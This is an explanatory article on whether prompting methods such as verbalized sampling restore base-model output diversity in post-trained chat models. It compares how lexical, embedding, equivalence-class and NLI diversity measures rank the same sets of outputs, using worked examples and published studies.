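# Measuring whether prompting restores base-model diversity in chat models

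## What is being compared: base models, chat models and diversity prompts

Given any text, a large language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and it writes by drawing one token after another from those probabilities. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, much of it from the web. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. During post-training, developers train the base model further to follow instructions. This produces a chat model, the kind most people use. A chat model usually gives better answers than its base model, but less varied ones when it receives the same request many times. Some prompts make the answers more varied again. These prompts may restore all of the base model's variety, restore only part of it, or produce a different kind of variety,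 depending on which models, prompts and scores researchers compare.

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) shows a chat model that is asked for a joke about coffee five times, in separate calls, and gives the same joke each time, in which the coffee filed a police report because it got mugged. When the user instead asks for five jokes with their probabilities, the answers include a latte in therapy and a cold brew that took a gap year. A diagram in the paper shows the base model's probability spread over several such jokes. For real base-model output on the same subject, West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, collected four-line poems about coffee from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model and from Meta's chat version of it. Of the five chat poems they print, three open with the line "Rich aroma fills the air", and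 all five contain the words "lifting fog". One base poem describes adenosine at the brain's receptors, and another describes a drop of poison and an unrequited love.

### Post-training and mode collapse

Post-training usually has several stages. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, describe the standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the base model trains on example requests paired with good answers. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict which of two answers people prefer. In the last stage the fine-tuned model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The full reward for an answer *y* to a request *x* is

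R(x, y) = RM(x, y) − β · KL(π_RL(y|x) ‖ π_SFT(y|x))

where RM is the reward model's score and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution of answers has moved from that of the SFT model. The penalty therefore ties the chat model to the SFT model, which may already be narrower than the base. Nor did a larger penalty help: when Kirk and colleagues increased β, variety for a given request fell further.

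Many newer pipelines replace the reward model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains directly on the preference pairs, and add reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) examines Olmo 3, an open model family that went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in turn. The Olmo 3 developers released a checkpoint after each stage.

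Mode collapse is the concentration of a model's answers on a few of the many acceptable ones. The mugging joke is a good answer on its own, so the collapse becomes visible only when someone samples answers to the same request repeatedly. Researchers disagree about its main cause. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, attribute it to the narrow range of subjects in fine-tuning data, while Zhang and colleagues emphasize human raters' preference for familiar text.

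The term "mode collapse" came to language models from image generation, and the early evidence is now mainly of historical interest. Janus (2022), in *Mysteries of mode collapse*, compared OpenAI's base model davinci with its instruction-following model text-davinci-002. When asked "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same answer each time, often with more than 99% probability on a single token. Raising the temperature, which flattens the token probabilities, did not help. Little changed at 1.4, and the text soon became incoherent at 1.9. Changing the prompt sometimes helped, and Janus got fairly even random numbers from text-davinci-002 by having it simulate a Python interpreter. The post originally attributed the collapse to RLHF, but according to a later correction, text-davinci-002 was probably not trained that way.

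Kirk and colleagues then ran a controlled test on summaries of Reddit posts, using a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. For a given post, the RLHF model's summaries were much less varied than the SFT model's, both in their word sequences and in their embeddings (numerical representations of meaning). A third score, which counts contradictions and entailments between outputs, showed no meaningful difference. Their baseline was the SFT model, so the experiment measures the effect of the later training stages but not the total difference from the base model. In initial trials on general instructions, they also found no meaningful differences, which they attributed to using metrics designed for short outputs.

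### Why the base model is the yardstick

A single prompt that restores base-model diversity is far more informative than one that fails to. If a prompt brings a chat model's variety back to the base model's level, with the kind of answers the base model gives, then post-training had only made those answers improbable under ordinary requests, and users can get them back without retraining. If no tested prompt does this, post-training may have destroyed the variety, or nobody may have found the right prompt yet.

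Published conclusions conflict on whether prompting can restore a base model's diversity. Zhang and colleagues report recovering about two thirds of it and infer that aligned models keep much of their original variety. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the collapse in diversity lies in the model's weights and "cannot be addressed at inference time alone". At inference, however, they tested only suppressing the written reasoning that some Olmo models produce before answering, which differs from asking for several answers. Springer and colleagues did test prompts meant to elicit variety, and found that these raised it without closing the gap to the base model. They conclude that no prompting method would eliminate the collapse. That seems too strong for an experiment with two such methods, though the result does count against simple ones.

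### The prompts

Direct prompting means asking for one answer per call and sampling repeatedly. The alternatives change what the user asks for, what text precedes each answer, or both. The table gives the number of calls needed to produce 30 jokes with five jokes per list, as Zhang and colleagues did.

| Prompt type | What the user asks for | Calls for 30 jokes | Text that precedes each joke |
|---|---|---|---|
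| Direct | A joke about coffee | 30 | The request alone |
| List | Five jokes about coffee | 6 | The request and the earlier jokes in the list |
| Multi-turn | A joke, then another, and so on | 30, in one conversation | The whole conversation so far |
| Brainstorm first | Ideas for coffee jokes, then a joke based on them | Depends on the design | The request and the ideas |
| Verbalized sampling | Five jokes, each with its probability | 6 | The request and the earlier jokes with their stated probabilities |

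In verbalized sampling, the model writes the probabilities as part of its answer, and they are not taken directly from the network. In the coffee example, they range from 0.06 to 0.15 and add up to 0.47, which leaves about half for jokes not on the list. A variant of the prompt asks only for answers from the tails of the distribution, each with a probability below 0.10.

Every prompt type except the direct one makes answers depend on earlier text, which complicates the comparison. Thirty separate samples from a base model are independent, but a model writing the fifth joke in a list can avoid repeating the first four. West and Potts found a clear case of this when they asked for ten random integers between 0 and 10 in one reply. Random sequences of that length most often contain three repeats, as did the base model's, but the chat models' sequences most often contained none. A list can therefore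 cover the range of answers more evenly than random sampling would, without reproducing the base model's behavior.

Some prompts also specify what should vary. For creative writing, *Gacha Decoding* (2026) adds an instruction to vary stories along eight axes, including genre, setting, point of view and emotional resolution. Part of the resulting variety comes from the person who wrote the prompt. This may suit a user well, but it makes a high diversity score weaker evidence that the base model's own range has returned.

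### Getting an answer from a base model

Base models are not trained to answer requests. Given "Tell me a joke about coffee", a base model may continue with a second request, or with a forum user's complaint about the first. Researchers therefore write the prompt so that an answer is the natural continuation.

The simplest way to prompt a base model is to reword the request as context. West and Potts gave the base model plain text, without the markers that separate user from assistant in a chat model's input, and note that instructions often had to be framed as context instead of commands. For a joke, the text might be "Here is my favourite joke about coffee:". A second method is to write the start of the answer. Springer and colleagues started each base-model story with "Once upon a time", and Janus wrote a short question-and-answer transcript that stopped where a number had to come next.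 The third method, few-shot prompting, puts several finished examples before the part the model has to complete. The prompt might contain a joke about tea, a joke about trains and then the heading "Coffee".

These choices affect the base-model diversity that chat models are compared with. Examples make the base model more likely to produce a joke at all, but they also pull its jokes towards their own style. Filtering also matters. West and Potts discarded replies that did not fit the task and kept sampling until they had 1,500 valid integers or 20 poems of the right length. Temperature matters too. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every Olmo model at 0.6, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0. This keeps the conditions equal but probably lowers the base model's score. A paper's figure for "the base model's diversity" therefore applies to one model under one combination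 of prompt, filtering and temperature.

### Variety within and across prompts and models

Thirty jokes about coffee and one joke on each of thirty subjects are both sets of thirty jokes, but they test different things. Kirk and colleagues define the two quantities formally. Let D be any score that takes a set of outputs and returns a number. For each of N inputs, draw K outputs from the model and call the set O_i. Then

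per-input diversity = (1/N) · Σ D(O_i)

across-input diversity = D(the set made of the first output from each O_i)

The study sampled 16 outputs for each of 500 inputs. RLHF substantially reduced per-input diversity, the variation among outputs for the same input. It reduced across-input diversity, the variation among outputs for different inputs, much less, as one would expect when the inputs vary. Most work on diversity prompts concerns per-input diversity, since the complaint is that the same request keeps producing the same answer. However, a model can score well on per-input diversity and still use the same character names in stories on every subject, which only an across-input score would detect.

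Similarity between models is separate from repetition within one model. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, sampled 20,000 stories from four current models with five prompts and found that 11 words, including the names Elias and Mara, occurred in 88.3% of them, with little difference between models. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) measures repetition within a model and similarity between models separately. On a test of naming unrelated words, six models each drew on average about a quarter of their output from their ten most frequent words, and "galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the 30 most frequent words in all three model families. A prompt could reduce repetition within each model while all of them still drew on the same set of words, and comparing one chat model with its own base would not reveal this.

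### Share retained and gap closed

Two ratios express how far a prompt moves the chat model's diversity towards the base model's level. D_base is the base model's score, D_direct is the chat model's score under direct prompting, and D_prompt is the chat model's score under the prompt being tested.

share retained = D_prompt / D_base

gap closed = (D_prompt − D_direct) / (D_base − D_direct)

Zhang and colleagues report that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model scored 45.4 on a poem task, using an embedding score. Tulu 3, a chat model built from it, scored 10.8 under direct prompting after its DPO stage, and verbalized sampling raised this to about 30.3. Verbalized sampling therefore retained 67% of the base model's score (30.3 / 45.4) and closed 56% of the gap (19.5 / 34.6). The share retained is higher because it includes what the chat model already had under direct prompting, which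 was 24% of the base model's score.

The share retained also depends on the score's zero point. An effective number, for instance, cannot fall below 1, so if the base model's is 4, a chat model that gives the same answer every time still "retains" 25%. The gap closed avoids this problem but becomes unstable when the direct score is close to the base score, because the difference between them is the denominator. Either ratio can exceed 100%. Even a ratio of 100% shows only that the prompted answers are as spread out as the base model's on the chosen score, not that they resemble them.

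Both formulas require D_base, which outsiders cannot measure for most closed frontier models because the developers do not release the base models. Zhang and colleagues tested verbalized sampling on models from the GPT, Gemini and Claude series, but for these models they could compare it only with other prompts. Their headline result for creative writing is that verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of direct prompting. That ratio does not show how close the output comes to the base model's diversity. For example, if a prompt doubles a score from 20 to 40, the share retained is 100% if the base model scores 40 and 50% if the base model scores 80.

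Even a public base model may be an imperfect baseline. Janus thought that davinci was probably not the actual parent of text-davinci-002, so that early comparison may have mixed the effects of post-training with differences between two base models. Recent releases usually pair a chat model with the base model it was trained from, but these newer base models may be less clean. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) treats the older davinci-002 as relatively clean and cautions that newer ones, such as Llama and Mistral, may have trained on the output of other language models. If that output had already narrowed a base model's range, it would be easier for prompting to bring a chat model up to the base model's level of diversity.

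## Lexical, embedding and equivalence measures applied to the same outputs

The share retained and the gap closed are both calculated from a diversity score, and the choice of score can determine the result. Lexical measures count words and word sequences. Embedding measures turn each output into a vector and compute the distances between the vectors. Content measures group outputs by meaning, or test whether one output follows from another. Two invented sets of jokes show how much the results can differ between these types of measure.

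Set A is one joke in five wordings:

1. Why did the coffee call the police? Because it was mugged.
2. An espresso phoned detectives this morning, claiming somebody had mugged him.
3. My latte just reported a crime: thieves gave it a mugging.
4. Officers are interviewing one shaken cappuccino after last night's brutal mugging.
5. What makes hot drinks dial emergency services? Getting mugged, of course.

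Set B is five jokes in one template:

1. Why did the coffee call the police? Because it was mugged.
2. Why did the coffee leave the party? Because it was roasted.
3. Why did the coffee skip the prom? Because it was grounded.
4. Why did the coffee miss the train? Because it was latte.
5. Why did the coffee fire the barista? Because it was steamed.

Every joke has 11 words, so length doesn't affect the comparison. Someone collecting coffee puns would get one from set A and five from set B.

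### Word overlap

An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words. Distinct-n divides the number of different n-grams in a set by the total number of n-grams:

distinct-n = different n-grams / all n-grams

Set A has 55 words. Six of them repeat an earlier word ("mugged" repeats twice, and "the", "it", "a" and "mugging" once each). That leaves 49 different words, so distinct-1 is 49/55 = 0.89. In set B, the template has seven different words (why, did, the, coffee, because, it, was) and each joke adds three new ones, for a total of 7 + 15 = 22. Distinct-1 is therefore 22/55 = 0.40.

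Each joke contains ten pairs of adjacent words. No pair occurs twice in set A, so its distinct-2 is 50/50 = 1.00. In set B, five pairs recur in every joke ("why did", "did the", "the coffee", "because it", "it was") and each joke adds five new ones, so its distinct-2 is 30/50 = 0.60.

Self-BLEU adapts BLEU, a score for machine translation. BLEU finds the fraction of a candidate's n-grams that also occur in reference texts, takes the geometric mean over several values of n, and penalises candidates that are too short. Self-BLEU treats each output as the candidate and the model's other outputs as the references, then averages the results. High values mean repetition, so many papers report one minus self-BLEU. If we count only single words and word pairs, each joke in set B shares 8 of its 11 words and 5 of its 10 pairs with the others, so the set's self-BLEU is √(8/11 × 5/10) = 0.60. The jokes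 in set A share no pairs, so their self-BLEU is 0.

ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that two outputs share in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has L words, precision is L divided by the length of one output, recall is L divided by the length of the other, and ROUGE-L is their harmonic mean. For two jokes of 11 words each, this reduces to L/11. Any two jokes in set B share eight words in order, so their ROUGE-L is 0.73. In set A, five of the ten pairs share a single word and the other five share none, so the average is 0.05.

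All of these measures therefore rate the single reworded joke as far more diverse than the five different ones. The same thing happens with real model output. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025) prints two sets of four sentences about a couple, a dog and a park. One set describes different situations, including a walk without the dog, while the other mostly reshuffles one sentence. One minus self-BLEU, with n-grams of up to three words, is 0.486 for the varied set and 0.593 for the reshuffled one.

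Lexical scores are still useful. They take little compute, and anyone can check them by hand. Readers notice repeated phrasing, such as the opening line that recurs in the chat model's coffee poems, and lexical scores detect it. But they are misleading when a paper reports them as evidence about ideas.

### Text length and expectation-adjusted distinct

Distinct-n also falls as text gets longer, even if the writer's habits stay the same. A long text has already used most of the common words, so each further word is less likely to be new. Suppose that a program draws words at random from a vocabulary of V words, all equally likely. After C draws, the chance that a particular word has not yet come up is ((V − 1)/V)^C. The expected number of different words is therefore V[1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C]. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, use this expectation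 as the denominator in place of C. With N for the number of different words observed, expectation-adjusted distinct is

EAD = N / (V[1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C])

With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, the expected values are:

| Words drawn (C) | Different words (N) | distinct-1 | EAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 632 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 5,000 | 993 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

The program is the same in each row, but distinct-1 drops by almost four fifths. For comparisons between real systems, Liu and colleagues recommend a common vocabulary size, such as the language model BERT's 30,522. At that size the correction hardly affects the coffee jokes. The denominator for 55 words is 54.95, so the EAD scores for single words remain 0.89 and 0.40.

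Real writers do not use all words equally often, so the correction is approximate. Liu and colleagues found that EAD held steady across lengths on film subtitles and Reddit posts but still fell on Twitter, possibly because the character limit makes people pack more into longer posts. They also compared both scores with crowd workers' ratings of ten dialogue systems, a small sample for a correlation. The rank correlation with the ratings was 0.42 for distinct-1 and 0.62 for EAD on one dataset, and 0.62 and 0.65 on the other. The instructions asked workers to rate lexical diversity and to allow for the fact that new words are harder to add in longer sentences, the same adjustment EAD makes. The result supports EAD as a measure of vocabulary but does not show whether it tracks ideas. Correcting for length also would not change the ranking of sets A and B.

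### Distances between embeddings

An embedding model, or encoder, is a network that turns a text into a vector, with training that places texts of similar meaning close together. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The most common embedding score is one minus the average similarity over all pairs of outputs:

mean pairwise distance = 1 − (2 / (n(n − 1))) · Σ cos(xᵢ, xⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j

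Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, propose a measure that uses the same similarities but gives a number of items. It begins with a matrix K whose entry in row i and column j is the similarity of outputs i and j, with 1s on the diagonal. Dividing K by n gives a matrix whose eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ are never negative and add up to 1, so they can play the part of the shares of separate groups. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

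Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

This is an effective number, meaning the number of equally common and completely different items that would give the same entropy. It ranges from 1, when all outputs are identical, to n, when no two of the n outputs have anything in common.

Take four outputs that consist of two identical pairs, with a similarity of 0 between the pairs:

```
K = 1 1 0 0
    1 1 0 0
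    0 0 1 1
    0 0 1 1
```

Multiplying K/4 by either (1, 1, 0, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1) halves the vector, so the eigenvalues are 1/2, 1/2, 0 and 0. Their entropy is ln 2, so the Vendi score is 2. For the same outputs, two of the six pairs have similarity 1 and four have similarity 0, so the mean pairwise distance is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67.

The two scores diverge as the number of groups grows. In a large sample divided evenly among m unrelated groups, the Vendi score is m, while the mean pairwise distance is about 1 − 1/m. For two, four and eight groups, that distance is 0.50, 0.75 and 0.88. Friedman and Dieng point out this flattening, which strongly affects estimates of how much diversity a chat model retains. If a base model produces eight unrelated jokes equally often and a prompted chat model produces four equally often, the chat model retains 50% of the base model's diversity by Vendi score and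 86% by mean pairwise distance. Either figure could correctly be reported as the share retained.

The Vendi score can also give the same value to one dominant answer with a less common alternative and to two equally common answers that resemble each other. If three of four outputs are identical and the fourth is unrelated, the eigenvalues are 3/4 and 1/4 and the score is 1.75. The eigenvalues and score are the same if the outputs form two pairs, with identical outputs within each pair and a similarity of 0.5 between the pairs.

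For the coffee jokes, the ranking by embedding measures depends on the encoder. Suppose, for illustration, that every two jokes in set A have a similarity of 0.85 and every two in set B a similarity of 0.60. The mean pairwise distances are then 0.15 and 0.40, and the Vendi scores are 1.7 and 2.9. Set B scores as more diverse, although its effective number is well short of five and the single reworded joke in set A counts as nearly two. An encoder that responded more to sentence structure might give similarities of 0.70 for set A and 0.80 for set B, also hypothetical values. The Vendi scores would then be 2.4 and 1.9, which would rank set A higher, as the lexical measures do.

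*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) raises the same concern. It compares 990 ideas from people with 990 from GPT-4o under a default prompt, using two embedding methods. The first links ideas whose cosine similarity exceeds a threshold and treats each connected group as one concept. It finds 98.8% unique concepts in the human pool and 47.8% in the model's. The second uses each idea's distance from the average of the rest, and gives scores of 11.6 for the human pool and 6.9 for the model's. The human pool scores higher on both, but the model's score is 48% of the human score with the first method and 59% with the second.

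Researchers can reduce the influence of wording before they compute distances. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) had a language model rephrase 400 product ideas and compared their similarity before and after, to test whether it came from topic or phrasing. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) compared base and chat models on solutions to climate change. They worried that irrelevant text from the base models would inflate the baseline, so they had GPT-5-mini extract key terms from each answer and calculated the mean pairwise distance between the terms. In a check on 195 outputs, the extraction recovered 94% of the terms that a person had marked. But because they pooled all terms from 50 answers, the score also includes distances between terms in the same answer. A model could therefore score well by giving several different solutions in each answer,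 even if it repeated them across answers.

### Equivalence, entropy and contradiction

The most direct approach is to group answers that are functionally equivalent, meaning that a user who has seen one would gain nothing from the other. The simplest measure is then the number of groups, or equivalence classes. Set A has one class and set B has five. Human readers, a language model acting as a judge, or a trained classifier like the one in the benchmark NoveltyBench can do the grouping.

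A count of classes does not reflect how often each one occurs. If a model tells the mugging joke 96 times in 100 and four other jokes once each, the count is five, the same as for a model that tells each joke 20 times. Semantic entropy takes frequency into account. If p_c is the fraction of outputs in class c, then

semantic entropy = −Σ p_c ln p_c

Entropy is 0.22 for the 96-to-4 split and ln 5 = 1.61 for the even split. Their exponentials, 1.25 and 5, are the effective numbers of classes. Entropy treats all classes as equally different, so five puns about coffee, each in its own class, score the same as a pun, a limerick, a short dialogue, a fake advertisement and a riddle.

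Both measures also depend on how similar two answers must be for the judge to put them in the same class. A judge who focuses on the shared opening "Why did the coffee" might put all of set B into one class, lowering its count from five to one. Pairwise judgments can also be inconsistent. A judge may match the first answer with the second and the second with the third, yet find the first and third different. If any chain of matches forms a class, answers with little in common can end up in the same class through a series of small differences.

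Another kind of content measure uses natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. A classifier labels each pair of outputs. In a simple version, the score is the average over pairs, with a contradiction counting as +1, a neutral pair as 0 and an entailment as −1. Karouzos and colleagues, following earlier work by Stasaski and Hearst, report NLI diversity on a different scale, where values above 1.0 mean that contradictions outweigh entailments.

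NLI scores suit answers that make claims. If one answer is that a policy will work and the next is that it will fail, the wording may barely change and a lexical or embedding score may be low, but the NLI score is high. NLI scores are less useful for jokes and stories. A joke about a coffee that misses a train neither entails nor contradicts one about a coffee that skips a prom, so set B would probably score near 0 however many jokes it held. A high score can also come from incoherence. Karouzos and colleagues found contradictions among one Olmo model's answers on contested topics, but could not determine whether these reflected several points of view or incoherence.

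The table below gives the results for both sets. A higher score always means more diversity. The embedding rows use the first pair of illustrative similarities (0.85 and 0.60). The NLI row shows the scores if the classifier labels every pair in set A as entailment and every pair in set B as neutral.

| Measure | Set A: one joke, five wordings | Set B: five jokes, one template |
|---|---|---|
| distinct-1 | 0.89 | 0.40 |
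| distinct-2 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| EAD, single words | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| 1 − self-BLEU, words and pairs | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 1 − mean ROUGE-L | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| Mean pairwise distance (illustrative) | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Vendi score (illustrative) | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| Equivalence classes | 1 | 5 |
| Semantic entropy | 0 | 1.61 |
| NLI diversity (assumed labels) | −1 | 0 |

### Tevet and Berant's tests of form and content

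Set A and set B are extreme by design. To test the measures on less artificial text, researchers need sets whose diversity they already know. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, obtained such sets by controlling how they were produced. They then calculated the rank correlation between the setting they controlled and each automatic measure, and did the same for people's ratings of diversity.

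The study used three tasks: writing the last sentence of a short story, replying to a Reddit comment, and completing a three-word prompt. In the first test, language models wrote sets of ten responses at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2. Distinct-n correlated with temperature at 0.76, 0.89 and 0.91 on the three tasks, while human ratings correlated less strongly, at 0.69, 0.81 and 0.79. Tevet and Berant infer that temperature mainly changes the form of the text and has less effect on its content. Validating a diversity measure by raising the temperature may therefore favor measures that are sensitive to wording.

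The second test is close to the comparison between set A and set B. Crowd workers wrote five responses to the same context, making them as different in content and structure as they could. They then rephrased one of their responses five times, keeping the content and changing the form. For the question "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?", one varied set includes "Pretty much everything" and "Nothing, really", while a rephrased set includes "Not much" and "It was pretty dull". Each task had 100 sets of each kind, and ten other workers rated each set's diversity from 1 to 5.

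The table shows the correlation between each measure's score and the known kind of set and, in brackets, how often the best single cut-off on that score identified the kind correctly. Guessing would be right half the time. The Sentence-BERT row uses the average pairwise cosine similarity of that model's embeddings.

| Measure | Story endings | Reddit replies | Three-word prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
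| distinct-n | 0.57 (77%) | 0.34 (67%) | 0.33 (68%) |
| Sentence-BERT | 0.77 (90%) | 0.59 (79%) | 0.68 (81%) |
| Human rating | 0.85 (95%) | 0.63 (81%) | 0.78 (89%) |

These correlations are better than they look because there are only two kinds of set. Even a measure that separated them perfectly would reach about 0.87, unless many sets had tied scores. The correlation for human ratings of story endings is close to that limit. On Reddit replies, Sentence-BERT came within two percentage points of the human raters' accuracy.

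Distinct-n's correlation was above zero partly because new content usually brings new words. To remove this effect, Tevet and Berant selected 3,000 sets in which distinct-n had almost the same distribution in the varied sets as in the rephrased ones. Its correlation was then zero by construction, while Sentence-BERT still reached 0.63, 0.53 and 0.73 on the three tasks. Human ratings of a sample of 200 of these sets per task had higher correlations of 0.78, 0.70 and 0.84.

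In a pilot, raters gave low diversity scores to sets that were varied but badly written, so the main study had workers rate the quality of one response first and then told them to ignore quality when rating diversity. Asking specifically about content gave much the same results as asking about diversity in general. The study covers only sets of short responses, and its encoders date from 2019 or earlier. It gives good evidence that lexical scores are poor measures of content diversity, but it doesn't show how large the gap between embeddings and human raters is today.

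### Validation studies from 2025 and 2026

Zhang, Peng and Bollegala repeated the comparison with twelve measures, using sets of sentences from three language models. Some sets contained ordinary sentences and their paraphrases, and others contained nonsense or sentences with shuffled words. GPT-4o rated each set for diversity, and on a sample of 70 pairs its preferences matched those of linguistically trained annotators 80.6% of the time. Embedding-based scores agreed well with GPT-4o's ratings on both kinds of set. Lexical scores were reliable for well-formed sentences but too high for nonsense. This is a particular problem when the baseline is a base model, because an incoherent passage full of rare words raises distinct-n as much as an original one.

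The finding that lexical scores work on well-formed text seems to contradict Tevet and Berant. A likely reason is that their crowd workers were told to change the form as much as possible, whereas ordinary paraphrases keep many of the original words, so both lexical and content measures rate them as repetitive. How badly a lexical score misleads therefore depends on how a chat model repeats itself, because distinct-n will detect reused phrases but not a single idea that is fluently reworded.

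Mean pairwise distance, the most popular embedding measure, did poorly in the largest comparison. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 embedding measures on three components of diversity: how many categories a dataset contains (variety), how evenly items are spread over them (balance), and how different the categories are (disparity). For each component, they built series of five datasets in which only that component increased, and checked whether each measure put the datasets in the right order. On sentences from Wikipedia, the average correlation with the correct order was 0.88 for the best measure, Graph Entropy, and 0.77 for the Vendi score. For mean pairwise distance, the correlation fell to roughly half its value on simulated data, and Su and colleagues advise against using the measure. No measure responded to only one component,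 which fits the two different ways of reaching a Vendi score of 1.75.

That advice may not fully apply to repeated answers from a chat model. Each dataset held 10,000 sentences and at least ten topics, and with that many topics mean pairwise distance is already close to its maximum. A sample of 16 chat answers might contain only two or three distinct ideas, and the measure is most sensitive to differences in their number when there are so few. The results also depended on the encoder. Mean pairwise distance was weak on variety and balance with one encoder, reasonable on both with another, and strong on balance but weak on variety with a third.

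The measures differed less in a smaller check on longer texts. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), Chen, Tong and colleagues asked five experts which of two sets of AI-written research proposals was more diverse. The Vendi score agreed with the experts in 87% of comparisons and mean pairwise distance in 81%. But in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), where three people rated sets of five stories from three training methods, cosine distance matched their ranking of the methods less well than the paper's own diversity score did. With only three methods to rank, a single change of order could reverse that result. The researchers also suspect that poor stories lowered the diversity ratings, as in Tevet and Berant's pilot.

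*One Model, Many Modes* (2026) provides the best case for using the three families of measures interchangeably. It compares scores from a language-model judge, embeddings and n-grams across 60 experimental conditions, and finds that all three lead to the same conclusions about which methods produce more diverse or more novel output. Agreement was weaker for individual outputs, and weakest between the judge and the n-gram scores. For sets of ten responses, the n-gram scores were close to their maximum once the judge rated diversity at 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, while embedding distance kept rising up to the top level. An n-gram score may therefore be good enough to show that one prompt beats another, but it is a poor way to measure how much of the base model's diversity a prompted chat model retains. Both models can score near the maximum, giving a ratio of almost 100%, even when a judge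 rates the base model's answers as much more varied.

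## Verbalized sampling and the claim of recovering two thirds of base diversity

Zhang and colleagues claim that verbalized sampling, a prompt that asks for several answers with a probability for each, recovers two thirds of a base model's diversity. They measure diversity by the mean pairwise distance between embeddings, a score that flattens as the number of distinct answers grows. Their theory of why the prompt should work implies that the answers can follow the base model's own distribution, so it predicts more than a higher score.

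### Raters' preference for typical text

Zhang and colleagues propose that people who compare answers tend to choose familiar-sounding text even when it is no better. They write the reward that results from such choices as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y|x) + ε(x)

where r_true is the real quality of answer *y* to request *x*, π_ref(y|x) is the base model's probability for that answer, and ε is noise that depends only on the request. The base model's probability serves as a measure of typicality, since a model trained on a large body of text gives high probability to common phrasing. If α is positive, the more typical of two equally good answers gets the higher reward.

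Reinforcement learning then maximises this reward minus β times the KL divergence from π_ref. The solution multiplies each answer's probability under π_ref by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The typicality term contributes a factor of exp((α/β) log π_ref), which is π_ref raised to the power α/β. The noise cancels in the rescaling, which leaves

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

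Among equally good answers, only the exponent γ matters. Suppose a base model produces four equally good coffee jokes with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. If α is twice β, then γ is 3, and the chat model produces them 64%, 27%, 8% and 1% of the time. The effective number of jokes falls from 3.6 to 2.4. With γ at 10, the most likely joke takes 95% and the effective number is 1.2. The jokes keep the same ranking, and raising the new probabilities to the power 1/γ would give back the old ones. If post-training worked only in this way, the base model's variety would still be recoverable.

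To test whether α is positive, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which each answer has separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with the same correctness rating, the answer with the higher probability under a base model usually got the higher helpfulness rating too. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, and a one-standard-deviation increase in the difference in typicality gave an answer 42% to 47% higher odds of being judged more helpful. In four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was the more probable one in 52% to 62% of pairs, depending on the dataset and the base model.

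This is good evidence that preference data favour typical text, but weaker evidence for the size of the effect. Equally correct answers can differ in quality, so the typical ones may also have been clearer. One of the four datasets, UltraFeedback, contains judgments from GPT-4 rather than people. The 0.57 also can't be used as γ in the formula, because the regression uses the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. Finally, the derivation measures the KL penalty against the base model, whereas the usual pipeline measures it against a model that has already been fine-tuned.

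### Asking for a distribution

Verbalized sampling prompts the model to sample its five responses at random from the full distribution. Zhang and colleagues explain its effect by supposing that a fully collapsed chat model always gives its most likely reply. Such a model would give the base model's most likely joke when asked for one joke. It would give its most likely list when asked for five, and picking from that list at random would make each joke equally likely. If asked for jokes with probabilities, it would give a weighted list, and picking according to the weights could in principle reproduce the base model's distribution.

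The proof shows that such a reply could exist, not that a model writes it. The reply would have to list every possible answer with an accurate probability for each, while the creative-writing prompt produces five jokes or poems out of an unlimited number. The creative-writing experiments also skip the step of picking an answer according to the stated probabilities. All five answers count equally in the sample, so the probabilities can affect the diversity score only by changing what the model writes.

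One test does use the stated probabilities. Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states with probabilities, averaged ten trials, and compared the result with how often each state appears in RedPajama, a public collection of pretraining text. The KL divergence between the two distributions was only 0.12. Direct prompting produced California 95% of the time and Texas in nearly all the other cases. The close match is the best support for the theory, but it concerns a single question with 50 well-known answers. RedPajama is also a stand-in for Claude's training text, and a model could have learned which states people mention most without having access to the distribution of replies it had as a base model.

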